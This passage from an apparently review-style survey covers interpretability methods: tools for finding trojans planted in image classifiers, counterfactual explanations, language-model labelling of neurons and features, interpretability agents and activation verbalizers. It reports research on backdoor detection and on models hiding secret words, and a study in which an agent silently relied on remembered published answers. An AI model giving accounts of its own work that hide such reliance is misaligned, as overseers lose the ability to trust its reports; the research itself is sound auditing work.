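They then used nine tools to produce images that should reveal the triggers. Six tools optimise an image or patch without a generator trained on photographs. Two search or retrain an image generator to make patches that push the network towards the wrong label. The ninth, SNAFUE, starts from such generated patches and looks up natural image patches that produce similar activations in the target network. The researchers split 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the results of one tool, and the tenth saw the results of all nine. Participants tried to pick each trigger from eight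 options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single tool helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time on average. All three tools that involve a generator were among the best four. The fourth was a form of feature visualization that draws each image with a small network instead of adjusting separate pixels. A trained generator therefore seems to help but is not essential.

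None of the nine tools revealed the style triggers, even though the network had learned them well. The style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of test images, while the natural objects worked on only 31% to 43%. Part of the reason may be that several of the tools can only produce a patch, which is a poor way to show a style that covers the whole image. Casper and colleagues point out that each tool imposes a different prior, and that it is hard to predict which triggers a tool will reveal. People did best on average when shown the output of all nine tools, but the margin was not statistically significant.

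Tools that don't generate images did no better. Casper and colleagues tested 16 methods that highlight the influential pixels of an existing image. Even when given images that contained the trigger, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at locating it.

The benchmark is small, and trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so ordinary flaws may be harder to find. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later round of tools set a new record on the benchmark, but concludes that helping people find trojans reliably remains difficult. The third-placed entry, described in *TextCAVs* (2024), generated no images. It links the target network's activations to those of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so that a researcher can type in a concept and test whether it affects a class. Its developers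 used it to identify all four of the competition's secret trojans. This method avoids errors from generated images, but someone still has to think of the right concept. In the developers' experiments on an ordinary classifier, a language model wrote the list of concepts.

### Counterfactuals without an image generator

Several recent methods avoid generating images. The method in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) finds the regions of a misclassified image that contributed most to the decision and modifies them using real images that the classifier labels correctly. DeX, the method in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, explains decisions in words. One model describes the image, and a language model shortens the description to tags. DeX then subtracts the direction for each tag, or combination of up to three tags, from the image's embedding, the list of numbers the classifier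 uses to make its decision. If subtracting "license" changes a photograph's label from private to public, then "license" is the explanation. DeX has no image generator that could leave out an object, but it can't test an object that the first model failed to mention.

Kelly and colleagues build counterfactuals from pixel values that the classifier treats as sufficient evidence of disease. They compared their method with a GAN and a diffusion model on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, counting a success only if the label flipped and the new image stayed within a given distance of the original. On the brain scans, their method succeeded in 85% of cases at a fairly strict limit on perceptual distance. The GAN also flipped most labels, but every image it made was further from its original in pixel distance than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. Its images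 were also unusually similar to one another, which Kelly and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned one simple transformation and applied it to every image.

Such an image gives little information about the scan it is supposed to explain. Even so, the comparison favours Kelly and colleagues' own method, which searches for the small changes that the comparison rewards. On the skin lesions, the GAN and the diffusion model had higher success rates when the limit on distance was looser. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that their method depends on the variety of its reference images, since it can only use pixel values that occur in explanations of those images. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

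The disagreement is partly about what a faithful counterfactual is. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) gives three conditions: the image is realistic, realistic images very close to it get the same new label, and the change runs in the direction to which the classifier is most sensitive. Its main measure is the share of label changes that transfer to other networks, which should exclude changes that exploit "weight-specific noise". Kelly and colleagues reject the first condition for auditing. A quirk of one network's weights is still a fact about that network, and a measure based on transfer penalizes explanations that reveal it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) do use generated images, but in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* they agree that the field has focused too much on image quality and small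 changes and neglected fidelity.

Still, people can act on realistic images in ways they can't with noise. Farid and colleagues made counterfactuals for photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, changing each one until the classifier gave the correct label. For a young bald eagle, the diffusion model added a white head, which suggested that the classifier fails on eagles too young to have one. Other images suggested that it confuses painted wooden spoons with maracas and closed-toe sandals with running shoes. The researchers first tried to test these ideas with another image generator, but it often could not follow the instructions, so they collected 50 real photographs for each kind of error. The classifier got 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals wrong. Retraining its last layer on half of the photographs reduced the error rates on the other half by 40%, 32%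 and 16%.

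## Labelling neurons and features with a language model

A language model can also write an explanation as a sentence, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week". In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most later labelling methods build on this approach.

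### Explain, simulate, score

The researchers first run the target network on 50,000 text excerpts and record the neuron's activation at every token. They show the explainer the 20 excerpts with the highest activations, and it writes a short label. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then receives the label and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts how active the neuron is at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

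Suppose a neuron responds to the word "Monday" and nothing else, and the explainer has labelled it "days of the week". On one six-word text, the numbers might be:

| | Shops | open | on | Monday | and | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Subtracting each row's average (1.33 and 3), multiplying the two rows token by token and adding up the products gives 48. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two rows' sums of squares, √(53.3 × 108) ≈ 75.9, gives a correlation score of 0.63. If the text had been "Shops open on Monday", the same wrong label would have scored 1, because nothing in the text could reveal the mistake.

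The score therefore depends on the excerpts and the simulator as well as on the label. A simulator that misreads a good label lowers the score, just as a weak reconstructor lowers the measured information in an activation's description. Bills and colleagues also worried that a label might help the simulator in a way that makes no sense to people. Atkinson and Feucht report that they checked this by asking people to compare labels, and that people preferred those with higher scores.

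### Stronger explainers and larger target networks

Most labels scored badly, and the average score was 0.151. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, but describes most of them as not very interesting.

Bills and colleagues then changed the size of one model at a time. Larger explainers wrote better labels, but the improvement was slow, and even GPT-4's labels were worse than people's. Larger simulators made better predictions, though still not as good as a person's. Scores dropped sharply as the target network grew. OpenAI suggests this may be because later layers are harder to explain, but depth can't be the whole explanation, because later studies did not find a steady decline from layer to layer. *SAEExplainer* (2026) presents an explainer trained specifically for SAE features.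 It did worst in an intermediate layer of both a 9-billion and a 27-billion-parameter target, and its results varied much more between layers in the larger one.

Bills and colleagues raised scores far more by explaining directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, and adjusted the direction until its activations better matched the simulator's predictions. After repeated rounds in layer 10, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. But the search selects for directions that GPT-4 can describe. It shows that the network has many of them, but not how much of the network's computation uses directions that GPT-4 can't describe.

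Ordinary neurons also turned out to be easier to label than the first scores suggested. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used fairly small models to label all 458,752 MLP neurons in a version of Llama 8B. An explainer wrote many candidate labels for each neuron, and an 8-billion-parameter simulator scored them. The researchers kept the best labels and then trained the explainer on them.

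For one neuron, five candidate labels from the same explainer scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best label was word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". Another was mentions of stability and reliability, presumably because the explainer focused on the meaning of "stable" instead of the fragment "stab" within it. A researcher who had asked for only one label would probably have concluded that the neuron could not be explained. The explainer generated the candidates, but the best one was chosen using the neuron's real activations, much as a classifier's response is used to choose the best image from a generator.

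On 100 neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's labels scored 0.55. The comparison slightly favours the explainer, because it had 25 attempts per neuron while the expert made about three, and because the simulator had been trained on labels from a similar explainer. With a larger simulator without that training, the automatic labels still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator may learn links between labels and activations that people would not understand, which would raise scores without making the labels more useful.

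Scores rose more slowly with more candidates and approached a ceiling. Training the explainer raised that ceiling. The original explainer would have needed about 150 candidates to match the trained one with 50. An explainer with 8 billion parameters, which learned from the trained explainer's best labels, did slightly better than the trained one. It was the same size as the target network, so an explainer does not have to be much larger than the network it describes, at least by this measure.

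### Examples the explainer never sees

An explainer can describe only the pattern in the examples it receives. The research group EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If every example contains "don't", the label will probably be too narrow. If the explainer considers only the active word, it will write "the word stop", which is too broad. The broad label still tends to get a good simulation score, because a simulator that marks every "stop" as active gets a high correlation.

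*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a trade-off in choosing which examples to show the explainer. Examples that activate a feature most strongly lead to precise labels that miss its weaker activations, while examples from the whole range can lead to labels too broad to mean much. The excerpts are 32 tokens long, so a feature that tracks something over several pages is likely to get a poor label. The explainer also cannot label a feature that is never active in the sampled text. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active in 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% were never active, so most of these features were inactive because of the choice of text, which a better explainer would not have fixed.

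*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by changing one part of the process at a time and measuring whether individual features kept their scores. In the table, a value near 1 means they did, and a value near or below 0 means the new scores were unrelated to the old ones.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
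| The random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In simulation scores for two target networks, one small and one with 8 billion parameters, switching the explainer from Gemini Flash to GPT-4o-mini changed the scores of individual features noticeably, but drawing new examples scrambled them completely. Average scores over many features stayed fairly stable, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this. Both explainers are inexpensive models, and they may differ less from each other than from the best models. Still, if a feature's score depends this much on which examples are drawn, small gains from a better explainer will be hard to detect for individual features.

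van der Ben and colleagues also tested *detection*, in which a language model reads the label and sorts whole texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Detection scores held up better when the explainer changed (0.75 and 0.85), but they too were nearly random from one draw to the next (0.18 and 0.07).

### Concepts without words, and labels that only correlate

The vocabulary of the models involved is another limit. Choi and colleagues found that some neurons respond to special markers that separate the parts of a chat. Their simulator used the same markers for its own input, so it could not score any label that mentioned them until the researchers added four new symbols to its vocabulary. This was easy to fix because they knew what was missing. OpenAI notes that a neuron could also represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Researchers have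 tried to teach people and models new words for such cases.

A label may also describe something that merely tends to occur when the neuron is active. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the GPT-4 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They tested each label on sentences written with the help of GPT-3.5 and on sentences in which the neuron was active. On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the words and phrases that fit their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of those the neurons responded to. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test.

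Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". The usual score uses five excerpts in which the neuron is very active and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%, so the error would almost never affect the score.

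Even a label that predicts a neuron's activations perfectly leaves out what the network does with them. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help them count sentences. A label based on the input would be the same in both cases. When Huang and colleagues changed the neurons' values and watched the output, they found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts named in their labels.

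Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes one that clearly makes the target network write words about reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. An agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore changes the input to see what activates a feature and changes the feature to see what happens to the output.

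### Testing explainers on functions with known descriptions

Nobody has the correct label for a real neuron, so there is nothing to compare an explanation with. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions whose correct descriptions are known. Some compute with numbers or change strings of letters. Others imitate parts of a language model. For example, one returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America, and another gives a high value to any word related to road transport. The explainer is not shown how a function works. It has to choose inputs, run the function on them and then describe the function, which makes the explainer an *agent*, a model that decides on its own next steps.

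GPT-4 was the best agent, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. For the functions that respond to a concept, Schwettmann and colleagues also gave the models ten example words, two related to the concept and eight unrelated. To check each description, they had another language model use it to choose the matching word from three, so random guessing would score about 0.33.

| Model | Own experiments only | Ten examples only | Examples and experiments |
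|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With the examples, GPT-3.5 did almost as well as GPT-4, because most of the difference between them had come from the search for useful inputs. The agents usually began with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids or to *The New York Times*. This helps explain why labelling methods usually start from real text that activates the neuron. The two most obvious examples may still not be enough for a function with an exception, such as the one for capitals, and agents often missed the exception.

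The Llama-2 models often invented a function's output instead of calling the function. GPT-4 called the functions but sometimes misread the results. In one case, a function's value dropped from 8.05 to 1.23 as the input rose from 5 to 7, but GPT-4 reported that the drop happened between inputs of −6 and 0.

### Agents that run their own experiments

These models are now old, and newer agents follow more careful procedures. In *SAGE* (2025), one language model proposes labels for a feature, another writes texts to test them, a third analyses the resulting activations, and a fourth accepts, rejects or revises each label. *NeuronScope* (2026) deals with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Its agents break a complicated label into single conditions, group the conditions that mean the same thing, and explain each group separately.

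*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent agents on the reverse task. Each agent received a concept, such as Portuguese text, and had to find the feature that represents it best among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model with about 9 billion parameters. The agents wrote test texts, looked at which features were active, and chose one. The paper compared their choices with features that human experts had selected.

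The best agent, Kimi K3, scored 65.82 overall, against 85.56 for the experts. The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that separate the concept from similar texts, such as English sentences about Portuguese (92.91 against 98.92). They did much worse on steering, which measures how far adding the feature to the network's internal state moves its output towards the concept (the best agent score was 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts). But the test was harder for the agents. Their tool for examining features showed only activations, so they had to choose features without seeing their effect on the output, while some of the expert features came from a public list of features known to be good for steering.

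Tan and colleagues found that the agents often designed sensible comparisons but then misread the measurements, as GPT-4 had done in 2023. Lack of general ability is probably not the only reason, since these agents are far more capable than the network they studied. But ability clearly helped, because the agents' ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with their ranking on a general test of AI ability.

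### Recall mistaken for analysis

An explainer may also have learned the answer before it examines the network. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built from Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that researchers had already analysed by hand. The best known, in GPT-2 Small, helps the network continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received a list of the circuit's parts and had to work out what each part does by running experiments. Another language model then compared its answers with the published ones.

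The agent's answers were often close to the published ones. It made about 14 tool calls for each part, yet did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and asked to answer immediately. Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data. Claude listed the individual attention heads by layer and number, with their published roles.

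Claude knew the published answer, but its work as the agent had not made this obvious. It never mentioned recognising the task, usually did not use the original paper's terms, and got some attention heads wrong. For another circuit, Claude did not recall the paper but could guess an algorithm similar to the published one. GPT-5, which judged the answers, also showed signs of remembering the Mary and John circuit.

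This is substitution from the explainer's knowledge of the research literature. To measure its effect, Haklay and colleagues replaced the experimental results with a mixture:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Shuffling the data substantially reduced Claude's accuracy once α was above 0.7, so Claude was using the data and not relying only on memory. Below that, accuracy hardly changed, either because memory made up for the noise or because the real pattern was still visible through it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

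Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would lose marks on a benchmark based on the published description.

They therefore propose a test that does not use published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. This gives a measure of distance between heads, which can show whether an agent has grouped similar heads together. For the Mary and John circuit, the experts' grouping scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's averaged 0.03. The test removes the dependence on human judgment, but an agent that remembered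 the experts' grouping would still score well. It also checks only the grouping, so the agent could group the heads correctly but describe their function wrongly. Functions that researchers generate for testing, like most of those in *FIND*, protect better against recall but are much simpler than real networks.

### Whether explainers can keep up

OpenAI argues that this approach "scales with the pace of AI development" because more intelligent models will write better explanations. The evidence partly supports this. Larger explainers wrote better labels in 2023, fine-tuning brought small explainers up to the level of a human expert on the usual score, and more capable agents were better at finding features in 2026.

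But target networks are improving too. This matters because, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, an explainer has to reproduce, at least roughly, the computation leading up to a feature to say which inputs activate it. If the target network is highly capable and working on a difficult problem, this may be as hard as solving the problem. For example, a feature that activates when a proof contains a subtle error is easy to name if the explainer can spot the error, but looks almost random if it can't. Describing the feature's effect on the output may be easier, because the explainer only has to recognise a pattern in what the network writes.

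Bills and colleagues found that explanation scores rose slowly as the explainer model grew and fell sharply as the target model grew. This seems to count against OpenAI's position, but the study changed only one model at a time and labelled single neurons, many of which have several meanings. The result doesn't show what would happen if both models grew together, or if researchers labelled SAE features instead.

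A target network could serve as its own explainer, which would make the explainer as capable as its target. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning lets a language model describe its own features, working from the features themselves instead of example texts. It also reports that explainers more similar to the target network explained its features better. However, a network used as its own explainer would have the same blind spots in both roles.

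## Describing activations with a second language model

A verbalizer works from the activation itself, without example texts, so in principle it could report things that no such text would reveal, such as information the target network conceals in its output or a result it has computed but not yet output. It is hard to tell whether verbalizers do this, because a verbalizer is a language model and can give a sensible answer to most questions from what it learned in training.

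### Putting an activation in place of a word

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a method that needs no training:

1. Run the target network on a text and save the activation of one token at one layer.
2. Write a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "The capital of X is".
3. Run the verbalizer on this prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
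4. Let the verbalizer finish the computation and write its answer.

If the verbalizer is a copy of the target network, researchers can insert the saved activation unchanged. If it is a different model, they usually first fit a linear map from the target's activations to the verbalizer's.

In one example, the target network, Vicuna 13B, processed the text "Diana, Princess of Wales". The second prompt was a list of names with short descriptions, ending in the placeholder. The researchers inserted the last token's activations from successive layers at the placeholder, and a copy of Vicuna generated the missing description.

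| Layer | What the verbalizer described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title for queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles, famous for her beauty and charity work |

The network seems to start from "Wales" alone and take in the earlier words layer by layer. But the activation at layer 6 only has to identify Diana, and the verbalizer could add the marriage and the charity work from its own information about her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, so the method shows what a model can decode from an activation, not necessarily what the activation stores.

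Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use nearly the same procedure with a request to summarise the inserted "message", and noticed that the model often keeps writing after it has described the activation. If it writes that Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction, perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation. They therefore score each word:

score = probability of the word with the activation inserted − probability without it

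Both probabilities are conditional on the earlier words. After "Mount Everest is a popular", the word "tourist" is likely under both, so its score is near zero.

Checking how likely the verbalizer's text would be without the activation identifies text that only continues what came before, but it can miss other information the verbalizer adds. Suppose the activation represents Everest and the prompt asks for a country. The verbalizer answers "Nepal", which gets a high score because it would have been an unlikely answer without the activation. But the verbalizer may have relied on its own memory to know that Everest is in Nepal.

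### Training a verbalizer to answer questions

An untrained verbalizer has never seen an activation in place of a word. LatentQA, a method and dataset from 2024, trains a language model to read activations, using pairs of questions and answers about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this training to more kinds of questions in *Activation Oracles* (2025). An activation oracle is a copy of the target network, fine-tuned to answer questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?" about one or more inserted activations.

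Their method adds the activation v to the placeholder's own activation h after the second layer:

new h = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Rescaling v to the size of h gives every inserted activation a similar weight, whichever layer it came from. It also discards v's original size, so the oracle can't tell an unusually large activation from an ordinary one that points in the same direction.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

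- **System prompts.** The LatentQA data consist of artificial conversations in which hidden instructions tell an assistant to, for example, talk like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions about the assistant's tone or rules.
- **Classification.** These are yes-or-no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
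- **Context prediction.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after a stretch of text, using only the activations from that stretch. This needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on a task they had not been trained on: identifying the secret word in models that other researchers had fine-tuned to play Taboo. These models give hints about the word without saying it, and the word does not appear in the prompt. The oracles named it in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the network's internals. Across all the tests, oracles trained on all three kinds of data did best in ten of twelve comparisons.

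### When the answer was in the input

Someone who can read the target network's input can answer most of these training questions without seeing any activations. The same is true of many questions researchers have used to test verbalizers. Information is *privileged* if it can be obtained from the network's internals but not from its input. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li and colleagues checked whether the usual tests require privileged information.

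In these tests, the target network reads a short text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to name that country's currency. Other questions ask where a dish comes from, which sport an athlete plays or which company made a product. Li and colleagues used two 8-billion-parameter models, each describing its own activations. As a control, they gave the same model the question and the original text, but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

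| | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The trained verbalizers did no better than a model that had never seen the target's activations. Small differences between untrained methods mean little, because the Patchscopes average for Llama 3 rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same tests in a different order.

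A verbalizer could have got its answers by rebuilding the input text from the activations, a process called *text inversion*. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 to do only this, on 8.8 million passages. Given the activations of all the tokens at one layer, it reproduced new texts almost word for word. When a copy of Llama 3 answered the questions from these reconstructions, its average accuracy was again 0.64. Reconstructions from a single activation kept the sentence structure but changed details, such as a release date of May 2, 2003, which became September 23, 2003.

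Verbalizers may or may not work by text inversion, and these tests can't show which. A better test has to use questions whose answers are in the target network but not in its input.

### Facts about invented people

Li and colleagues therefore invented 72 people and fine-tuned target networks on their biographies and interviews with them. Each person had a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the first version, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second version shuffled the facts between people, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. In the third, the names and facts were all made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria and played Zephyrball. The target then read only "My name is" and the name, and the verbalizer had to state each fact.

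These are the results for the country question, with a Llama 3 verbalizer trained on LatentQA:

| What the target had learned | Answer counted as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | The country it learned | 0.72 |
| Shuffled facts | The country it learned | 0.03 |
| Shuffled facts | The country that fits the name | 0.94 |
| Invented facts | The country it learned | 0.00 |

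When the facts were shuffled, the verbalizer gave the answer the name suggested. An auditor who asked what this network had learned about Mohammad Aziz would be told that he was from Pakistan, a stereotype that comes from the verbalizer's own training rather than from the network.

With invented facts, the trained verbalizer and Patchscopes both had zero accuracy on all six attributes. The target model had learned the facts, since it completed sentences such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" with accuracies between 0.50 and 0.92, depending on the attribute. The explanations omitted them. A verbalizer is very unlikely to write a word it has never encountered, such as "Zephyrball".

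However, the verbalizer may not be the only cause. The target's parameters contained the facts, but the activation may not have contained the sport, since nobody had asked the target about sport when it produced the activation. In that case, by the data processing inequality, no verbalizer could have recovered the sport from the activation. To check whether activations contained such facts, Li and colleagues made a larger invented world of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, and trained a linear probe on the activations. The probe's accuracy averaged 25% over the six attributes, compared with 10% for guessing among ten equally common answers. So the activations seem to have contained some information about the facts, but possibly not much.

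The researchers then taught the invented world to the verbalizer instead. The target was an ordinary Llama 3 that had not been trained on it. A faithful verbalizer would score zero, because the target had not learned those facts. The trained verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. This is substitution, since an answer that names Zephyrball can only have come from the verbalizer.

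Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses. There were at most ten options, and Patchscopes was scored as correct if an attempt at any layer of the verbalizer was correct. But even a lucky guess is substitution here, because only the verbalizer has seen the list of options.

Li and colleagues also paired a verbalizer that had learned about the invented world with a target that had learned the facts. The trained verbalizer's accuracy averaged 0.24 over the six attributes, compared with 0.27 when the target had not learned the facts. For Patchscopes, the averages were 0.35 and 0.37. The two tests were not set up as a matched pair, but if the verbalizers had been reading the facts from the target, their scores should have dropped sharply when the target lacked them.

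The wording of the question can also override the activation. After the target model processed text about a New Zealand coin, the researchers asked the trained verbalizer to name the currency and added that it "must be" the shekel. The verbalizer answered that it was.

The study used only small models, and Li and colleagues leave open whether verbalizers become more or less faithful as models get larger. Most of the tests are question answering, but two others, which trace how a network works out who a name refers to, showed the same pattern.

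### Better training data

LatentQA was also the only verbalizer training that Li and colleagues tested. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the version with shuffled facts about 100 people and tried their more broadly trained oracles on it. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with all three kinds of data. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the extra kinds of data made no clear difference for it. Karvonen and colleagues don't know how high a perfect verbalizer would score. Their fine-tuned target models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not be firmly represented in the activations.

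There is other evidence that verbalizers can pick up privileged information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of three target models that read identical text but were each hiding a different word. A verbalizer trained by reconstruction named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions, which it could not have done from the text alone.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrong and don't express doubt. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, partly blame LatentQA, because many of its questions ask for details of a prompt that are probably hard to retrieve from activations, so a model trained on them may learn to guess. They replaced these questions with ones about the target network's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before an answer. A language model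 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, ideally one that the text of the first part does not answer but the activations might.

Changing only this dataset raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance level. All their changes together raised it to 0.435 and made the answers less vague. They still call the gains in ability marginal and say the oracles often hallucinate. So the oracle's errors come partly from what its training rewarded, but better questions have not removed them.

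Bauer and colleagues also recommend asking the same question several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Filtering this way removes guesses that change between attempts. It would probably not remove the error about Mohammad Aziz, because a verbalizer that relies on a stereotype is likely to give the same wrong answer every time.

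### A network that explains itself

Li and colleagues' results suggest that, if errors arise because the verbalizer's knowledge differs from the target's, researchers could address them by making the verbalizer from the target itself. This approach relies on what Barez and colleagues call the *privileged access hypothesis*, which holds that, with the right prompting or training, a model can report things about its own internals that an outsider could not reliably work out from its behaviour.

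*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tested whether a model explains itself better than a stronger outside model does. The researchers took SAE features from the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, with labels from the explain-and-simulate method. They trained several models to write a feature's label from only its direction, then tested them on new features and on complete activations. Both scores in the table have a maximum of 100. The first measures agreement with the existing labels, and the second measures how well the description predicts when the network is in a similar state.

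| Model that writes the description | New features | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (same as the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (earlier release) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, better translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| No model: copy the most similar feature's label | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is far more capable than the target, yet it described the target's activations less well than the target did, and even less well than copying a label did. It also had to learn to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. When the researchers trained this translation beforehand, the gap mostly closed on features and partly closed on complete activations. The earlier Llama release did as well as the target. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to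 the target's, which a different model can also have. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same argument about such results in general, attributing them to the shared format and not to introspection.

The reason may not matter much to someone who wants a good description, but it matters for the question of limits, because another model with a good enough translation of the activations might catch up.

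Self-explanation also needed less labelled data. With 0.8% of the labelled features, Llama 3.1 8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen3 8B reached between 24% and 66%. But self-explanation still depended on training. In another test, the models had to predict how removing a hint from a question would change Qwen3 8B's answer. Qwen predicted the outcome exactly in 8.9% of cases before training and 83.4% after, while a trained Llama 3.1 8B did so in 58.1%.

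Other comparisons also mostly favour using the target model to describe its own activations. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama 3's activations, Ministral scored between 0.00 and 0.20 on the question sets where Llama 3 had scored between 0.41 and 0.84. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one verbalizer for several families of models, reports that a verbalizer from outside the target's family does worst at extracting precise facts and can match one from the same family at identifying the general topic.

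However, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* that small models from outside the target's family can do better than verbalizers made from the target. The small models first reconstruct the source text from an activation, and a separate language model then answers questions using only that text. Anyone can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from. Because the method is explicitly text inversion, it helps with hallucination but is not designed to find what the network knows beyond its input.

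Studies that don't use activations disagree about whether a model can predict or explain its own behaviour better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models on identical data about one of them, and both predicted that model's behaviour equally well. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also found that a model explained its own behaviour better than another model did, and that it described its current behaviour better than the older behaviour it had been trained to explain.

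### What self-explanation costs

A copy shares the target's blind spots, which is a reason to use a larger verbalizer, but *Patchscopes* found mixed evidence that larger ones do better. When Vicuna 13B described the activations of Vicuna 7B, its descriptions of people and things were generally closer to Wikipedia's than those of the 7B model. But a larger model has also memorized more of Wikipedia, so part of the improvement may be substitution. Among the Pythia models, the smaller model did better.

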